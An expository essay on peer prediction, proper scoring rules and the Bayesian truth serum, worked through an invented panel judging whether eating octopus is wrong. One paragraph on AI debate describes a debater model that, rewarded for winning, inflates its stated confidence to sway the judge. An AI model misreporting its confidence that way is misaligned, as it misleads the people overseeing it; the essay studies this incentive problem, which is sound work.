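# Peer Prediction and the Bayesian Truth Serum for Scoring Moral Claims That Never Resolve

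## Why a stated moral confidence cannot be scored like a forecast

Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest reports when there is no answer key. For example, a customer might rate a plumber, a volunteer might label a photograph, or an expert might estimate how many deaths a policy prevented. The person collecting these reports cannot easily check them, so the methods score each report by its statistical relation to other people's reports. The best-known related method is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents collectively predicted. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 of the many methods proposed since.

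Moral claims look like an obvious use for such methods. People and language models attach probabilities to claims like "eating octopus is wrong", though no official will ever announce whether such a claim came true. A speaker who says "80% that this is wrong" is stating a moral confidence, but it is hard to say what would make that number good or bad. The answer is fairly simple for a weather forecast, and the comparison shows what the moral case lacks.

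### How a forecast earns a score

A proper scoring rule scores a stated probability against an outcome so that stating one's real probability gives the best expected score. The idea owes a lot to meteorologists. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the scoring schemes of his day tempted forecasters into "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they expected in order to get a better score. He proposed that they state probabilities and be scored on the squared errors.

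For a yes-or-no event, let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let r be the probability the forecaster reports. The Brier loss is

(x − r)²

and lower is better. (Brier's own formula adds up the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice these.) Now suppose the forecaster privately believes that the event has probability q. She expects a loss of (1 − r)² with probability q and a loss of r² with probability 1 − q:

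q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q − 2qr + r² = q(1 − q) + (q − r)²

The first term, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no choice of r changes it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when r = q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when the honest report is the only best one, as it is here.

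The logarithmic score has the same property. The loss is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it does not, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens has an infinite loss. The distance between x and r does not have this property, though it looks just as reasonable as a rule. The table gives the expected loss under all three rules for a forecaster who believes that rain tomorrow has probability 0.7.

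| Report | Brier loss if it rains | Brier loss if dry | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A scoring rule can easily reward overconfidence by accident. A forecaster who believes a claim is 70% likely to be true gets her best expected Brier or log score by reporting 0.7. If she is scored on the absolute distance between her forecast and the outcome, she does best by reporting 1. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that, under this distance rule, reporting 0 or 1 gives a better expected score whenever the forecaster's belief is anything other than exactly one half.

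The guarantee is about expected loss, so a single day proves very little about skill. If tomorrow is dry, an honest forecast of a 0.7 chance of rain loses 0.49, while a guess of 0.5 loses only 0.25. Skill shows over many forecasts. Brier gave ten actual forecasts from a period when it rained on three of the ten occasions. On his scale, which doubles these losses, the forecaster scored 0.19, while forecasting the true rain frequency of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. He also compared 85 forecasts with the weather and found that it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had given 80% or more. This check, called calibration, needs known outcomes, as the score does.

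Lehmann also points out that honesty is the best strategy only for people who care about their average payment and are indifferent to risk.

### The missing outcome

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes forecast scoring as a game against Nature. The forecaster quotes a distribution, Nature reveals the actual value, and the forecaster receives a penalty that depends on both.

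Suppose a speaker in this game reports 0.8 for the moral claim "eating octopus is wrong". She should lose 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Computing her loss requires setting x to 1 or 0, and no observation ever settles which. The speaker may well have a real degree of belief q, and the algebra above still holds on paper. But because nobody can compute her loss, in practice she faces none, whether she reports 0.8, 0.99 or 0.01.

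An organiser could of course enter something else in place of x. It might be his own opinion, or the majority view in a poll, or a court ruling. Call the substitute z, and let s be the speaker's probability that z will come out as 1. The same algebra gives an expected loss of

s(1 − s) + (s − r)²

and her best report is now s. Suppose she is 80% confident that eating octopus is wrong but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the poll will go that way. Her best report is 10%. The rule remains strictly proper and she has done nothing dishonest; the organiser has simply collected a good forecast of a poll. Whatever goes into the outcome slot settles what the report is a probability of, and that holds for every substitute for an outcome, however cleverly somebody constructs it. (What a moral probability could be a probability of in the first place is a separate problem.)

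### Late, costly, counterfactual and never

Plenty of questions have no answer available when the report comes in, and most of them are in better shape than the moral ones. A remark of Lehmann's gives a way to tell them apart. Suppose the organiser will learn the outcome only with some probability c, and charges nothing if he does not learn it. The forecaster's expected loss becomes

c × [q(1 − q) + (q − r)²]

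For any c above zero, the best report is still q. In Lehmann's example, an organiser can collect honest beliefs about whether each of ten scientific studies would replicate, as long as there is some chance that someone will replicate at least one. The incentive weakens as c falls. With c = 0.01, someone who reports an exaggerated 0.9 instead of an honest 0.7 loses 0.0004 on average rather than 0.04, so the organiser would need to raise the stakes a hundredfold to compensate. At c = 0, the expression is zero for every report, so raising the stakes has no effect.

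The outcome of a late question arrives too late to do much good. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. The question has a true answer that people will eventually know, but the forecasters will be dead by then. The problem is worse when the outcome decides whether anyone gets paid. Lehmann describes a manager who asks an employee for the probability that the firm goes bankrupt next quarter, with payment after the quarter ends. The employee collects only if the firm survives, so her best report is zero, whatever she thinks. The formula requires c to be independent of the outcome, and here it isn't.

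The organiser could find the answer to a costly question but would rather not pay for it. *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) gives the failure rate of a vacuum cleaner and the success rate of a plumber as examples. Spot checks work for these questions because they make c small but positive.

Counterfactual questions are harder to score. Jurca and Faltings ask what growth would follow if the central bank raised interest rates by half a point. If the bank does not raise them, nobody will ever see the answer. Collecting a conditional forecast for each policy and scoring whichever one applies does not solve the problem, as Karger and colleagues explain, because conditional forecasts can be good forecasts without measuring the policy's effect. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more COVID deaths with a mask mandate than without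 one, because governments impose mandates when deaths are already high. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) adds that schemes of this type have to choose the action partly at random, which few governments would accept. Still, both sides of an argument about interest rates agree that running the economy twice, once under each policy, would settle it if that were possible.

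Moral claims fail at that last step. Two people can agree about the octopus's nervous system, how fishermen kill it, the law and the polls, and still disagree about whether eating it is wrong. No amount of time, money or experiment would produce an observation that both had agreed in advance to treat as the outcome. Much of what people say when they argue about octopus is factual. Whether octopuses feel pain, for example, is a question for biologists, though the answer may be slow or expensive to get. One could imagine scoring a forecast of what they will conclude, but their conclusion would not settle whether eating octopus is wrong.

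All of this is compatible with moral claims being true or false. Even if "eating octopus is wrong" has a definite truth value, c is still zero, because nobody can observe that value.

Srinivasan and colleagues' unverifiable questions include content moderation decisions, such as whether a post breaks a platform's terms of service. That is hard to determine, but the platform wrote the terms and can appoint someone whose ruling counts, whereas nobody has that authority over moral claims.

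*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the working paper that introduced peer prediction in the narrow sense, lists reasons why there may be no usable outcome to score a report against. One is that no objective outcome exists, as with a product's "quality". Another is that the outcome is public but depends on the person reporting. For example, an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can always make her own low rating come true. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a verdict in place of the truth, because the person being scored may influence the verdict.

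### Why ask a debater for a confidence

The same problem arises in AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, either a person or another model, decides. AI safety researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, since each debater has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument that the judge might miss. The organiser usually assigns the sides, so a debater's eloquence gives little information about which answer the model would bet on. A stated confidence could supply that information. If a debater argues strongly for "wrong" but puts only 55% on it, the judge learns something the speech alone would not have told her, and over many debates she could learn whose numbers to trust. But the numbers are informative only if exaggeration is penalised. If a debater is rewarded for winning and judges find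 certainty persuasive, it has an incentive to say 99% whatever its actual confidence. In a debate about a fact, a proper scoring rule can penalise a debater who says 99% and turns out to be wrong, with a Brier loss of 0.98. In a debate about octopus, the only verdict available comes from the judge, whom the debater has been trying to persuade.

### Two judges and an octopus

If a moral claim never resolves, we can only score a stated confidence in it against other people's answers. A small example with invented numbers shows what information those answers contain.

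Several careful judges each consider the claim "eating octopus is wrong". The population of such judges is in one of two states. In state H, 80% of them agree with the claim after reflection, and in state L, 55% do. Nobody knows which state holds, and each has probability 1/2.

Each judge has a private signal, which here is how the claim strikes her after thinking about it. The signal is either "wrong" or "not wrong". The judges also share a common prior, meaning that they start from the same probabilities (one half for each state, and 80% and 55% within the states) and differ only in their signals. This is a strong assumption, because a vegan and a squid fisherman would have to agree beforehand on how likely it is that most careful judges condemn eating octopus, even if they disagree about whether it is wrong.

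What should a judge who finds it wrong expect of a peer, a second judge drawn from the same population? Before anyone has thought about the claim, the chance that a given judge will find it wrong is

½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.675

Finding it wrong herself is some evidence for state H, since judges do so more often in that state. By Bayes' rule her probability for H becomes

(½ × 0.80) / 0.675 = 0.593

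which leaves 0.407 for L. Her probability that the peer also finds it wrong is therefore

0.593 × 0.80 + 0.407 × 0.55 = 0.698

A judge who does not find it wrong goes through the same steps. Her signal had probability 1 − 0.675 = 0.325, of which state H contributes ½ × 0.20 = 0.10. Her probability for H is 0.10 / 0.325 = 0.308, and for L it is 0.692. So she expects the peer to find it wrong with probability

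0.308 × 0.80 + 0.692 × 0.55 = 0.627

Both sums assume that the judges' reactions are independent once the state is fixed, so one judge's reaction is evidence about another's only through what it suggests about H and L. If the judges had all read the same article, both sums would be wrong.

The second judge disagrees with the majority, knows it, and still expects her peer to say "wrong". The difference between 0.698 and 0.627 is the only trace her own reaction leaves on what she expects of others. Miller and colleagues call a signal stochastically relevant when it shifts this expectation at all, and their own example has the same form with a wider gap. A product is of high or low quality with equal probability, 85% of buyers have a good experience with a high-quality one and 45% with a low-quality one, and the two expectations come out at 0.71 and 0.54. (The paper prints 0.51 for the first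 of these in one place, a slip, and uses 0.71 in the calculation that follows.)

The two examples use the same arithmetic, but H and L mean different things in each. In the product example, H is a property of the product, and a good vacuum cleaner would be good even if no buyer ever rated it. In the octopus example, H and L describe how many careful people react in a certain way, and the derivation never uses a probability that eating octopus is wrong. A judge could therefore be 95% sure that it is wrong and still consistently assign a probability of 0.698 to her peer agreeing. State H could be a population that has noticed something true about octopuses, or one that has become squeamish about tentacles. If we assumed that careful judges tend towards the moral truth, H would be evidence of wrongness, but nothing so far supports that assumption or rules it out.

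When an outcome is available, a forecaster's best report is her real belief, whatever anyone else does. Paying judges by comparing them with each other also removes that guarantee. Lehmann notes that once the reward depends on other people's reports, the respondents are playing a game with one another. The most one can hope for is a truthful equilibrium, in which nobody gains by misreporting as long as everyone else reports honestly.

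Output agreement, the simplest peer-prediction scheme, pays two judges a dollar each when their answers match. If her peer answers honestly, a judge who finds eating octopus wrong should say so, since she then wins with probability 0.698. But a judge who does not find it wrong wins with probability 0.373 if she tells the truth and 0.627 if she lies, so honesty is not an equilibrium. The scheme does have two uninformative equilibria, one in which every judge says "wrong" regardless of what she thinks and one in which every judge says "not wrong". In both, everyone collects the dollar every time, nobody can do better by deviating alone, and the organiser learns nothing.

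Output agreement fails because both kinds of judge make the same best guess about the peer's answer. To separate them, a payment has to depend on the probabilities they assign, 0.698 and 0.627, and not just on which answer they think is more likely.

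## Peer prediction on a single question

### Paying for a match

Under output agreement, a judge who does not find eating octopus wrong has a reason to say "wrong" anyway. If every such judge conforms, the organiser receives a unanimous "wrong" whether 80% of careful judges find it wrong or only 55%, so he cannot tell which is the case.

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, study what information people reveal when they are paid for matching answers. Their main example is the ESP game, in which two players see the same picture, type words for it, and score when a word matches. The game has collected labels for over 100 million images. A player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because her partner may not know the species. Waggoner and Chen prove that payment for agreement has an equilibrium in which both players answer from their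 common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on. The equilibrium is strict, so a player who deviates alone does worse.

Common knowledge is often enough to label pictures well. The octopus judges share much less. Neither knows how the claim struck the other, so they share only the prior, which makes "wrong" the more likely answer at 67.5%. Judges who answer from common knowledge will therefore all say "wrong", however the claim struck them.

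Asking for a number does not help. Suppose the organiser asks two judges what share of careful people find eating octopus wrong, and pays them more the smaller the squared gap between their answers. A judge who finds it wrong honestly estimates 69.8%, and one who does not estimates 62.7%. But each does best by giving the number she expects the other to give. If she expects an honest answer, that number is 67.7% for the first judge and 67.2% for the second. If each keeps adjusting for the other's adjustments, both end up at 67.5%, the estimate they shared before considering the question. Waggoner and Chen prove that this kind of reasoning always converges on the common-knowledge average.

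When players must pick one of two answers, the same reasoning can lead them to an answer that both know is false. In Waggoner and Chen's example, a hidden shape is a star with probability 0.40 and a triangle with probability 0.60. Ann always sees which it is. In 25% of cases, Ben can tell that it is a triangle. Otherwise he is unsure, but a star is slightly more likely, so his honest answer is "star". When Ann sees a triangle, there is a 58% chance that Ben is unsure, so she says "star" to match him. Ben then expects Ann to say "star" every time, so he says it too, even when both know the shape is a triangle.

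Waggoner and Chen also prove that a mechanism without an answer key can guarantee a strict equilibrium that draws on more than common knowledge only if it assumes limits on what the players may know. An organiser who wants the judges' private reactions therefore has to assume something about how those reactions are related.

### Scoring the prediction behind a report

Miller and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2005) make a strong assumption of this kind, that the organiser and all the judges know the prior. The organiser then proceeds as follows.

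1. Each judge reports "wrong" or "not wrong".
2. For each report, the organiser works out by Bayes' rule what a judge with that reaction would expect of a peer. "Wrong" becomes a prediction of 0.698 that the peer says "wrong", and "not wrong" becomes a prediction of 0.627.
3. He picks a peer and applies a proper scoring rule to the prediction, with the peer's actual report as the outcome.

The judge never states a probability or does any of the arithmetic. Under the Brier loss, her report and the peer's report together determine what she loses:

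| | Peer says "wrong" | Peer says "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says "wrong" (prediction 0.698) | 0.091 | 0.487 |
| Judge says "not wrong" (prediction 0.627) | 0.139 | 0.393 |

Suppose the peer is honest. A judge who finds eating octopus wrong expects to lose

0.698 × 0.091 + 0.302 × 0.487 = 0.211

if she says so, and 0.216 if she says "not wrong". A judge who does not find it wrong expects to lose 0.234 if she is honest and 0.239 if she conforms. Honesty is now the better choice for both.

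It works because agreement on the less expected answer counts for more. Matching a peer who says "wrong" lowers a judge's penalty by 0.048, while matching a peer who says "not wrong" lowers it by 0.094. A judge therefore does best to say "wrong" only if she thinks the probability that the peer will say it is above about 66.3%, which is halfway between the two predictions. Under output agreement the break-even point was 50%, and both kinds of judge were above it.

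Miller and colleagues prove that any strictly proper scoring rule gives this result, provided that different signals lead to different expectations about the peer. They also show that two signals produce identical expectations only by coincidence, so the condition almost always holds. But the expectations can differ only slightly, which makes the penalty for lying small. A judge in the octopus example who lies adds only 0.005 to her expected loss. If the organiser scales the payments so that the best and worst outcomes in the table are a dollar apart, she expects to earn 1.3 cents more by being honest.

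Paying judges to reflect costs even more. A judge who says "wrong" without reflecting expects to lose 0.2199, while one who reflects and reports honestly loses 0.2183 on average. Miller and colleagues point out that the organiser can multiply all the payments by a constant without disturbing the incentive to be honest, and can make the constant large enough to compensate judges for their effort. If thinking carefully about octopuses takes a judge one dollar's worth of time, the constant has to exceed 600. The best and worst payments for this one question would then be about $240 apart.

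### What the organiser has to know

For products, Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. A website can group its products by the share of buyers who liked them and count the products in each group. An organiser with a new moral claim could look at how people answered earlier ones, but would have to decide which of those resemble it. Answers about eating squid might be a good guide, but those about eating dogs might not.

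The judges may also disagree with his prior. Miller and colleagues would let them report their own beliefs about how answers will be distributed, ideally before they see the item, because people may unconsciously revise those beliefs afterwards. That seems workable for a restaurant or a grant proposal, but it is harder with a moral question that a judge has been arguing about for years.

A worse problem arises when a judge knows something about her peers that she cannot express in her report. Suppose she finds eating octopus wrong but has learned that most of the panel grew up in fishing villages, so she thinks there is only a 60% chance that her peer says "wrong". That is below the break-even point of 66.3%, so her best report is "not wrong". Miller and colleagues compare this with Canice Prendergast's model of yes-men, in which an employee has her own opinion and some idea of what the boss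 will think. No scoring rule can recover the opinion alone in that case. They advise asking about enough separate dimensions that the raters' other knowledge no longer helps them predict each other. On moral questions, people usually know a lot about who tends to think what, so the list of dimensions could become very long.

The yes-or-no signal is a simplification too. A claim usually strikes people as wrong to some degree, and they turn that into a yes or a no. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models people who do this with a threshold, and finds that mechanisms with a truthful equilibrium for yes-or-no signals generally lose it when the signals are graded. The octopus payments show why. They reward a judge for saying "wrong" when she thinks the chance that her peer will say "wrong" is above 66.3%, but a judge who only just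 finds the claim wrong has no particular reason to put that chance at 66.3%.

Miller and colleagues have a partial solution for the case where a product is one of two types and a higher signal is always stronger evidence of the good type. The organiser can choose the cutoff between reports so that every rater wants to follow it. With two reports, the cutoff is the signal at which a rater thinks the good and bad types are equally likely. For the octopus panel, "wrong" would mean "my reaction makes me think that the 80% population is more likely than the 55% one", which is a statement about the panel.

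A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how confident the judge is. A judge who is 60% sure that eating octopus is wrong and one who is 95% sure both say "wrong" and get the same score. The organiser could offer ten levels of confidence and apply the same proof, but would need to know, for a judge at each level, how likely a peer is to choose each of the ten.

### When everyone says "wrong"

So far the peer has been honest. If the peer always says "wrong", whatever she thinks, the first column of the table applies. A judge loses 0.091 by saying "wrong" and 0.139 by saying "not wrong", so she says "wrong" as well. This is an uninformative equilibrium, and a comfortable one, because the average loss under honest reporting is 0.218. Moving from universal honesty to universal "wrong" saves each judge about 0.127, roughly 25 times what she would lose by lying to an honest peer. (Everyone saying "not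 wrong" is an equilibrium as well, but at 0.393 nobody would choose it.)

Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem as long as the payment depends on one peer. In any such scheme where honesty is a strict equilibrium with yes-or-no signals, a judge who knew the peer's report would do best to match it. Honest judges sometimes fail to match, and blind agreement never does. If we weight the two blind-agreement losses by how often an honest peer gives each answer, the average is

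0.675 × 0.091 + 0.325 × 0.393 = 0.189

The expected penalty for honesty is higher than this average, so at least one kind of blind agreement must carry a lower penalty than honesty. Jurca and Faltings had proved this for all such schemes by 2005. Waggoner and Chen extend the concern about uninformative equilibria to every mechanism without an answer key. If we ignore the signals and treat the payments as an ordinary game, any equilibrium of that game is also an uninformative equilibrium of the original, and ordinary games nearly always have an equilibrium.

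People do not necessarily find the equilibria that exist in theory. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested how over 3,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, would play. In the game's story, children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types, which hand out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks the children which sweet they got and pays them according to everyone's claims. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' past claims.

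Under one payment rule that Gao and colleagues describe, honest play earned 0.91 on average, while making the same claim every time earned 1.20 or 1.50, depending on which sweet was claimed. Where this blind agreement paid more than honesty, most players settled on it. When the payments made it unprofitable or removed its simplest forms, players abandoned it but did not become honest. Most people who played without peer prediction were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that these payments may do harm when telling the truth takes no more effort than playing strategically.

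Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, object that the test was hard for the method. Reporting a sweet takes almost no effort, so there was little for the payments to improve. The players also saw only the payoffs, whereas a real surveyor would tell people that honesty is an equilibrium and encourage it. The repeated rounds probably also helped the players coordinate, and judges who answer a single question would not have them. But judges who know that most people condemn eating octopus don't need practice to guess which answer to agree on. The wider evidence does not settle the matter, since Lehmann describes the empirical support for such mechanisms as limited and generally weak.

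### Repairs and what they cost

The best-known fix compares each report with several others. Jurca and Faltings, in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2009), score a report against at least four others and pay most when it matches all but one of them. Gao and colleagues describe a four-player version that scores each player against the other three. A player who agrees with two of the three earns 1.50 or 0.90, depending on the answer, and one who agrees with all three earns 0.15. Honest players average 0.50, so players who all give the same answer regardless of what they believe earn less than honest ones.

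The organiser has to find such payments with an optimisation program instead of the simple formula. Other uninformative equilibria can also remain. Another of the four-player rules that Gao and colleagues describe eliminates blind unanimity but still allows an equilibrium in which three players always give one answer and the fourth always gives the other. The repair also works poorly for claims on which honest people agree. If nearly everyone on a panel thinks that torturing a child for fun is wrong, honest judges will be unanimous nearly every time and receive the low payment for unanimity.

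Kong and colleagues want honest reporting to score strictly higher than any other equilibrium, including those in which people randomise or behave differently from each other. To achieve this, they choose the scoring rule carefully and use everyone else's reports as the reference. Their method requires signals with only two values and a prior that the organiser knows and that treats all judges alike. Receiving a signal must also make the same signal in others more likely. Finally, one answer must be more likely than the other in advance, because otherwise a group that swapped its labels would look just like an honest one. The octopus panel meets this last condition because the prior probability of "wrong" is 67.5%, but a claim that divided people evenly would not.

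Miller and colleagues propose a cheaper defence, in which the judges pay each other and nobody can influence what she pays. The payments always sum to zero, so no conspiracy can make all the judges better off. But honest judges also earn nothing on average, and if everyone agrees blindly, each gets exactly zero without having to think about the question. Miller and colleagues would also choose the reference judges at random after the reports are in, and send suspicious patterns to an outside expert. An expert can inspect a vacuum cleaner, but it is not obvious who could serve as the expert on the moral question about the octopus.

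Another possibility is to ask the same people many questions, which makes it easy to spot someone who always answers "wrong". This requires different payments and doesn't help when there is only one claim to score.

### Matching on purpose

Experimental economists have found a use for payments that make people conform. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber wanted to measure social norms, defined as collective perceptions of how appropriate an action is. They asked 199 people to judge the choices open to someone in a dictator game, where one person decides how to divide money with a stranger. The raters marked each choice on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The instructions explained "socially appropriate" as "consistent with moral or proper social behavior", so the question was at least partly moral.

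Everyone received $7 for coming. At the end the experimenter drew one action at random, and raters whose rating of it matched the most common one in their session earned another $5 in Pittsburgh or $10 in Michigan. The scale had no neutral option, because Krupka and Weber expected raters to choose the midpoint as an easy way to match each other.

One group of 107 raters read about a decision-maker who starts with $10 and may give some away. The other 92 read about a game in which both people start with $5 and the decision-maker may give or take. The possible divisions are the same in both. Krupka and Weber converted the marks to scores between −1 and 1, and the averages show that raters expected others to be harsher about taking:

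| Final division | Giving version | Average | Taking version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Take or give $0 | 0.93 |

The ratings also helped predict how other people behaved when they played such games for money. Krupka and Weber estimate that people will give up roughly $5 to do something socially appropriate rather than inappropriate.

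This is output agreement with more than two raters. It is a good way to learn what people think others condemn, but it gives a rater no reason to reveal what she condemns herself. Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping all $10 still earns the bonus by marking it "very socially inappropriate", since 82% of raters did. Krupka and Weber say that they pay people to match others, not to reveal their personal preferences. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that the ratings are much the same whether the raters are dictators, recipients or uninvolved third parties. That is reassuring if the aim is to measure a shared norm, but if the aim were to learn each rater's own view, it would be a reason to wonder whether the method was hiding differences between them.

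In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment online in 2024 with 751 Americans and again found that people rate taking as worse than giving. They also compared matching with other ways of asking, including having people rate the actions without a bonus. These direct ratings showed the largest difference between taking and giving, and the matching method showed the smallest. The direct ratings also best predicted what people in the original experiment had done. About half of the matching group misunderstood the task at first, and paying for matches did not significantly change the ratings.

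Huffman and colleagues warn that people asked directly about controversial subjects may give the answer that makes them look good, and nothing in the method discourages this. Their direct question also concerned social appropriateness, which they distinguish from a person's own moral standard, so an organiser could not learn from either method how confident a rater is that an act is wrong.

Some computer systems, called oracles, settle questions of fact by paying for consensus. In Augur, a prediction market on the Ethereum blockchain, token holders rather than a central referee determine how an event turned out. They stake tokens on an outcome, and those who back the one that prevails gain at the expense of those who backed another. For a question like who won an election, the reporters can all look up the answer and expect each other to do the same, so the answer they all expect is normally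 the true one. If the question were whether eating octopus is wrong, the same payments would lead reporters to whichever answer they expected the others to back, and the system would record that answer as the outcome and pay out the bets on it.

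## How the Bayesian truth serum pays for surprisingly common answers

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method requires the organiser to know in advance how each kind of judge will expect her peers to answer, and he usually doesn't know this for a new moral claim. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removes this requirement by having each judge answer the question and then predict what share of the others will choose each answer. The organiser only has to know which answers are possible.

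Prelec designed the method for questions where nobody can check whether an answer is honest. *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) includes questions whose true answer differs between respondents, such as "Have you had more than twenty sexual partners over the past year?", and questions whose true answer is the same for everyone, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The claim about eating octopus could be of either kind, depending on whether the organiser wants to know each judge's impression of it or whether it is true. The method scores both kinds in the same way.

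### The formula

A judge who gives answer k and predicts shares y₁, y₂ and so on receives

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of respondents who gave answer j, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The logarithms are natural.

The first part is the information score. It is positive if the judge's answer is more common than the respondents collectively predicted and negative if it is less common, so an unpopular answer can score higher than a popular one. The second part is the prediction score, a logarithmic score for the judge's forecast. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The organiser can set the weight α to any positive number.

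When α is 1, the judges' scores add up to zero. A share x̄ⱼ of the judges receives the information score for answer j, so the average information score is Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(x̄ⱼ / ȳⱼ). Because ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of the predictions, its logarithm is the average of their logarithms, so the average prediction score is Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(ȳⱼ / x̄ⱼ). These two averages cancel, which would not happen if ȳⱼ were an ordinary average of the predictions.

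The judges cannot all gain by conspiring, as with the zero-sum payments that Miller and colleagues proposed, but blind agreement still pays as much as honesty on average. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, count this as a weakness, since Prelec shows only that honesty pays at least as much as the alternatives. With α below 1, an honest panel averages slightly more than zero, so blind agreement pays a little less than honesty.

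### The octopus panel, scored

In the octopus example, an honest judge predicts that 69.8% of the others will say "wrong" if she finds it wrong herself, and 62.7% if she doesn't. Suppose the panel is very large. In state H, 80% of the predictions are 69.8% and the remaining 20% are 62.7%, so their geometric mean is

0.698^0.8 × 0.627^0.2 = 0.683

The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

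| | State H | State L |
|---|---|---|
| Share saying "wrong" | 80% | 55% |
| Collective prediction for "wrong" | 68.3% | 66.5% |
| Information score for "wrong" | +0.158 | −0.190 |
| Share saying "not wrong" | 20% | 45% |
| Collective prediction for "not wrong" | 31.5% | 33.2% |
| Information score for "not wrong" | −0.454 | +0.304 |

A judge doesn't know the state when she answers. If she finds eating octopus wrong, she gives H a probability of 0.593, so she expects

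0.593 × 0.158 − 0.407 × 0.190 = +0.016

for saying so, and −0.145 for saying "not wrong". A judge who does not find it wrong gives H a probability of only 0.308. She expects +0.071 for saying so and −0.083 for conforming. Each does best to be honest, even though the second judge knows that she is in the minority.

The incentive to be honest is also much stronger. If the organiser scales the payments so that the best and worst information scores in the table are a dollar apart, honesty is worth 21 cents to a judge whose honest answer is "wrong" and 20 cents to one whose honest answer is "not wrong". Under the single-peer scheme it was worth 1.3 cents to each. The incentive is stronger because the truth serum compares a judge with a whole population, while a single peer's answer is mostly noise.

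The prediction score does not affect these comparisons, because in a large panel it does not depend on the judge's own answer, but it does change the totals. With α = 1, an honest judge who thinks eating octopus is wrong expects a total score of −0.020, and one who doesn't expects +0.041. An organiser who wants volunteers would have to add a flat fee.

A judge's own opinion affects her estimate of how common that opinion is because her reaction is a sample of one from the population. Someone who draws a red ball from an urn of unknown contents should likewise raise her estimate of the share of red balls, though not by much. Psychologists have long found that people who hold an opinion give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't hold it, a pattern they named the false consensus effect. In *A market to read minds*, Baillon (2016) cites this research as evidence that people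 adjust their estimates this way in practice.

The judge also knows that people with the opposite reaction have adjusted their estimates the other way. A judge who does not find eating octopus wrong expects 37.3% of the panel to agree with her. She expects the collective prediction for her answer to be only about 32.7%, because most of the panel had the other reaction and underestimates how common hers is. So she expects her answer to be surprisingly common. A judge who does find it wrong expects the same of her answer, with 69.8% of the panel agreeing with her against a collective prediction of about 67.6%.

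### What the theorem guarantees

Prelec's theorem assumes an infinitely large population whose members share a prior about its make-up. Each person treats her signal as one independent draw from that population, and people with different signals form different expectations about everyone else. Honest answers and honest predictions are then a strict equilibrium, which means that anyone who misreports either one while the others are honest expects a lower score.

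Bayes' rule explains why the result does not depend on the octopus numbers. Write ω for the actual make-up of the population, p(ω) for its prior probability, and p(ω | k) for its probability in the eyes of a judge with signal k. If everyone is honest, the information score for answer k is

log[p(ω | k) / p(ω)] − Σⱼ ωⱼ log[p(j | k) / p(j)]

where p(j | k) is the probability that a judge with signal k gives to a peer having signal j. The first term measures how strongly signal k pointed to the make-up that turned out to be real. Finding eating octopus wrong raises the probability of state H from 0.5 to 0.593, so in state H this term is log(0.593 / 0.5) = 0.170. The second term measures how strongly, on average, the same signal pointed to the answers of individual peers. That comes to 0.012, and the difference is the 0.158 in the table.

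The first term is a logarithmic score for a belief about the population, so a judge does best on it by reporting her true signal. The second term gives her an incentive to lie, but it is weaker than the first term's incentive to be truthful, because a single peer's answer is one draw from the population and cannot carry more information than the population's full make-up. A judge who finds eating octopus wrong but says it isn't loses 0.172 on the first term and gains 0.011 on the second.

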